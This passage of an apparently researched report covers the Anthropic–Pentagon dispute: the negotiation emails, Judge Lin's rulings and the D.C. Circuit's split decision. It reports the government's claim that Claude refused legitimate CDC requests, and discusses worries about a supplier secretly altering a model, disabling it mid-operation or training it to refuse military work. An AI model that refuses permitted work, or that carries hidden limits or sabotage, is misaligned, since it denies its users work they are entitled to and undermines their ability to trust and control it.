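Amodei had told his staff that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because it hadn't given Trump money or praise. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public, which is a different accusation. The court could rule that punishment illegal without deciding whether the lack of donations or praise also played a part, so the ruling doesn't show whether a donation would have prevented it.

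Lin didn't investigate the donations. In August she summarized Amodei's theory, including the part about "not supporting President Trump," but made no finding on it. Anthropic's criticism also explains the history she relied on better than its lack of donations does. The company had given Trump nothing in the months when the Pentagon was praising Claude, and officials turned against it only after the argument became public.

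Lin's rulings support the memo in a broader way. Amodei believed the official reasons for punishing Anthropic were not the real ones, and in August Lin reached the same conclusion about the designation. She also came close to his claim that the red lines had made Anthropic unpopular, although she blamed the public argument about them more than the red lines themselves.

The lawsuits do little to settle the claims about donations and praise, which remain plausible guesses about why officials felt as they did. Officials who punish criticism may well enjoy flattery too, but many of the Pentagon's other suppliers presumably neither donate to Trump nor praise him, and Hegseth had not designated any of the American ones.

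### The emails released on 30 June

On 30 June, the emails between Amodei and Michael became public in one of the lawsuits. They run from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026, when Michael wrote that the two sides were very close.

In January, after weeks of silence, Michael wrote that he was "hoping that we are closer to engaging with your revised POV," according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). Amodei kept to his red lines and explained them at length in an email on 15 January, saying they came from how the models behave, not from second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise. Michael called the limits "just not workable" and offered Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles."

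Michael told Amodei, "There is no distinction in our world between weapons that are defensive or offensive." Michael had a practical point, since a drone that can destroy another drone can often destroy a truck too. Amodei had apparently proposed treating defensive weapons differently, which fits Anthropic's claim that its drafts always allowed missile defense. That proposal is hard to reconcile with the story that he would have made the Pentagon call him during a missile attack.

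On surveillance, Amodei told Michael that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" and that the law had not kept up. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user had intended. The Pentagon could in principle have tested for this second concern, which was about reliability, but testing could not have settled the first, which was a disagreement over whether the law was good enough.

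Amodei and Michael were still going over details on Sunday, 15 February. Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic negotiates with the Pentagon* reproduces a reply Amodei sent at 10:27 that night, thanking Michael and offering "a few points of clarification." In a later email, Amodei objected that the Pentagon's latest draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines." The Next Web dates that email to the day before Hegseth designated Anthropic, probably 26 February, since Hegseth posted on the 27th.

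The emails support Amodei's main claim to his staff about the talks. He had been making the same argument about legal surveillance to Michael for months, so he did not invent it to explain losing the contract.

The court record gives less support to Amodei's most specific claim, that near the end the Pentagon offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted one phrase about analyzing bulk acquired data. The emails journalists have quoted don't include this offer. If Amodei thought on 26 February that the draft removed the red lines completely, the two sides seem to have been much further apart than one phrase. The Pentagon may have improved its terms in the last day, or made the offer in a call. Michael's email of 4 March, which was mostly about bulk collection, makes Amodei's account easier to believe.

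The emails also make the memo's anger more striking. Lin described the private talks as consistently respectful, and Amodei wrote of his "tremendous respect and deference" for the Pentagon's expertise. Six weeks later, in a passage Lin quoted, he told his staff that much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying was "just straight up lies." He was therefore accusing both Altman and the Pentagon of lying. The quoted emails show Michael being blunt and inflexible, but they don't show him lying.

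The Next Web also reports, citing The Guardian and ProPublica, that Michael held stock in Musk's xAI, a rival of Anthropic. There is no evidence that this influenced him, but it was a conflict of interest because he was the official who negotiated with Anthropic and then wrote the case against it. Amodei did not include it in the five reasons he gave his staff.

### Lin's final ruling

At the hearing on 30 July, both sides asked Lin for summary judgment, a final decision based on the documents without a trial. According to Parloff, she told them that the government's evidence had not improved since March and that "if anything it's gotten worse."

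Harlow's best argument was that the Pentagon has to trust the supplier of an AI model because it can't fully check the model as it can other military equipment. Soldiers can take a rifle apart, but nobody can fully inspect a large language model, and each new version might include limits that the supplier hasn't disclosed. This concern is reasonable, and Anthropic itself says that AI models can behave in ways their makers did not intend. But it applies to OpenAI, Google and xAI as much as to Anthropic, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other models.

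So Harlow needed something specific to Anthropic. He mentioned the refusal to allow all lawful uses, an executive's question about a military operation, the public argument and the message to staff. He also said Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025.

The CDC case is the government's only concrete example of Claude blocking a federal agency's legitimate work, and it shows that safeguards can block people they weren't meant to stop. But the CDC was using the commercial version of Claude instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Nobody at the CDC suggested that Anthropic had caused the problem on purpose.

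Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, replied that a real saboteur would not take a public stand on contract terms, but would promise the Pentagon whatever it wanted and then do damage in secret. His argument is persuasive about deliberate sabotage, but less so about the worry that Anthropic might openly train its next model to refuse more military work. The Pentagon could, however, test such a model and decline to install it.

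On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In her 59-page order, she called the government's record "slim" because Michael's four-page analysis was the entire rationale. She was also troubled that the rationale had changed. On 17 March, Michael had sworn that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, after Anthropic explained that it had no access to the deployed models, he wrote only about the risk from future updates. The government's lawyers later said that access during operations was not the Pentagon's "true concern."

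They also gave inconsistent accounts of the cause. In March they argued that Anthropic could have avoided everything by accepting the contract, but they later claimed that the Pentagon feared hidden changes to Claude whatever the contract said.

Lin also found that Michael's risk assessment broke procedure. Pentagon regulations require the undersecretary for intelligence to assess the risk before a section 3252 designation, but Michael did it himself while he was also negotiating with the company.

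Lin set aside the designation and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, found that a permanent injunction was justified, and refused to delay it for the seven days the government had requested. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken only temporary steps or none at all.

### The D.C. Circuit's rulings

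The other lawsuit went worse for Anthropic from the start. On 8 April three judges refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while they considered the case, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reports. But they agreed to hear it quickly. Lin's injunction concerned a different designation and stayed in force, although The Next Web describes the judges' refusal as an appeals court reversing it.

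The same judges heard arguments on 19 May and ruled against Anthropic by two to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Katsas reasoned that Hegseth was responsible for weighing the risks of a new technology and had stayed within the limits of the statute and the Constitution.

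The result depended mostly on the definition of supply chain risk. Section 3252 covers what "an adversary" may do. The majority read section 4713 to cover "any person" who may "manipulate" a product in order to "deny" some of its functions, even without a bad motive. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority as saying it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions," because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." On this reading, training Claude to refuse certain military tasks could meet the definition.

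The majority also responded to the evidence that Anthropic has no access to deployed models, reasoning that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. Lin had found this same concern about updates inadequate under the narrower statute, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions about that statute.

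Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" had to mean something deceptive, because it appears in a list with words like "sabotage." She also warned that the company replacing Anthropic would have to agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat."

OpenAI's position shows why the majority's reading is worrying. OpenAI says it keeps full control over a safety layer that can refuse some requests, and its amended contract forbids certain kinds of domestic surveillance. If it trains a model to refuse that surveillance, it too is denying the Pentagon a function of the product. The Pentagon agreed to OpenAI's terms and might never object, but under the majority's reading, OpenAI would depend on the secretary's goodwill as much as on the statute. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology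 trade association CCIA, calls the decision troubling and criticizes the uncertainty it creates for contractors.

The two courts also disagreed about notice. Lin thought Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the designation. The D.C. Circuit held that the need to move quickly justified letting the company respond afterwards, and added that any mistake was harmless because Anthropic had since made its case to Hegseth and lost.

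In its free speech ruling, the majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety but found no link between that advocacy and the designation. It found that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic because the company refused an essential contract term, "not based on the company's support for greater governmental regulation of AI technology." This counts against Amodei's claim that supporting regulation was one of the reasons for Anthropic's treatment. It fits his claim about the red lines rather well, since Anthropic kept them by refusing that term.

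The finding is hard to reconcile with Lin's, though the two judges considered slightly different questions. Katsas wrote about Anthropic's general support for regulation, while Lin was mainly concerned with its public criticism of the Pentagon's position. Lin's view seems stronger on the measures that only she reviewed. Trump's order applied to agencies with no role in national security, and the government admitted that Hegseth had no authority for his ban on commercial dealings. A dispute over one contract term doesn't explain either measure, though it more plausibly explains why the Pentagon wanted Claude out of its own systems.

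Appeals of both decisions could take years. Bot Mutiny, citing WIRED, reported in October that Anthropic was considering its options, which could include asking more of the D.C. Circuit's judges to hear the case or going to the Supreme Court. The government's appeal against Lin's preliminary injunction had been on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The section 4713 designation remained in force after the September ruling, so the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work on them. Lin had struck down the section 3252 designation and the wider ban.

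### Anthropic's government business in late 2026

The Pentagon went ahead with removing Anthropic's products while the appeals were pending. Harlow told Lin in July that it would finish by 30 September, and in September the Pentagon said that it had already moved 90% of its classified AI workload away from the company. But Mongan said at the July hearing that most agencies were still working with Anthropic and that only two had paused their contracts. Lin also cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had started using Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring, weeks after Hegseth called the company a risk to national security.
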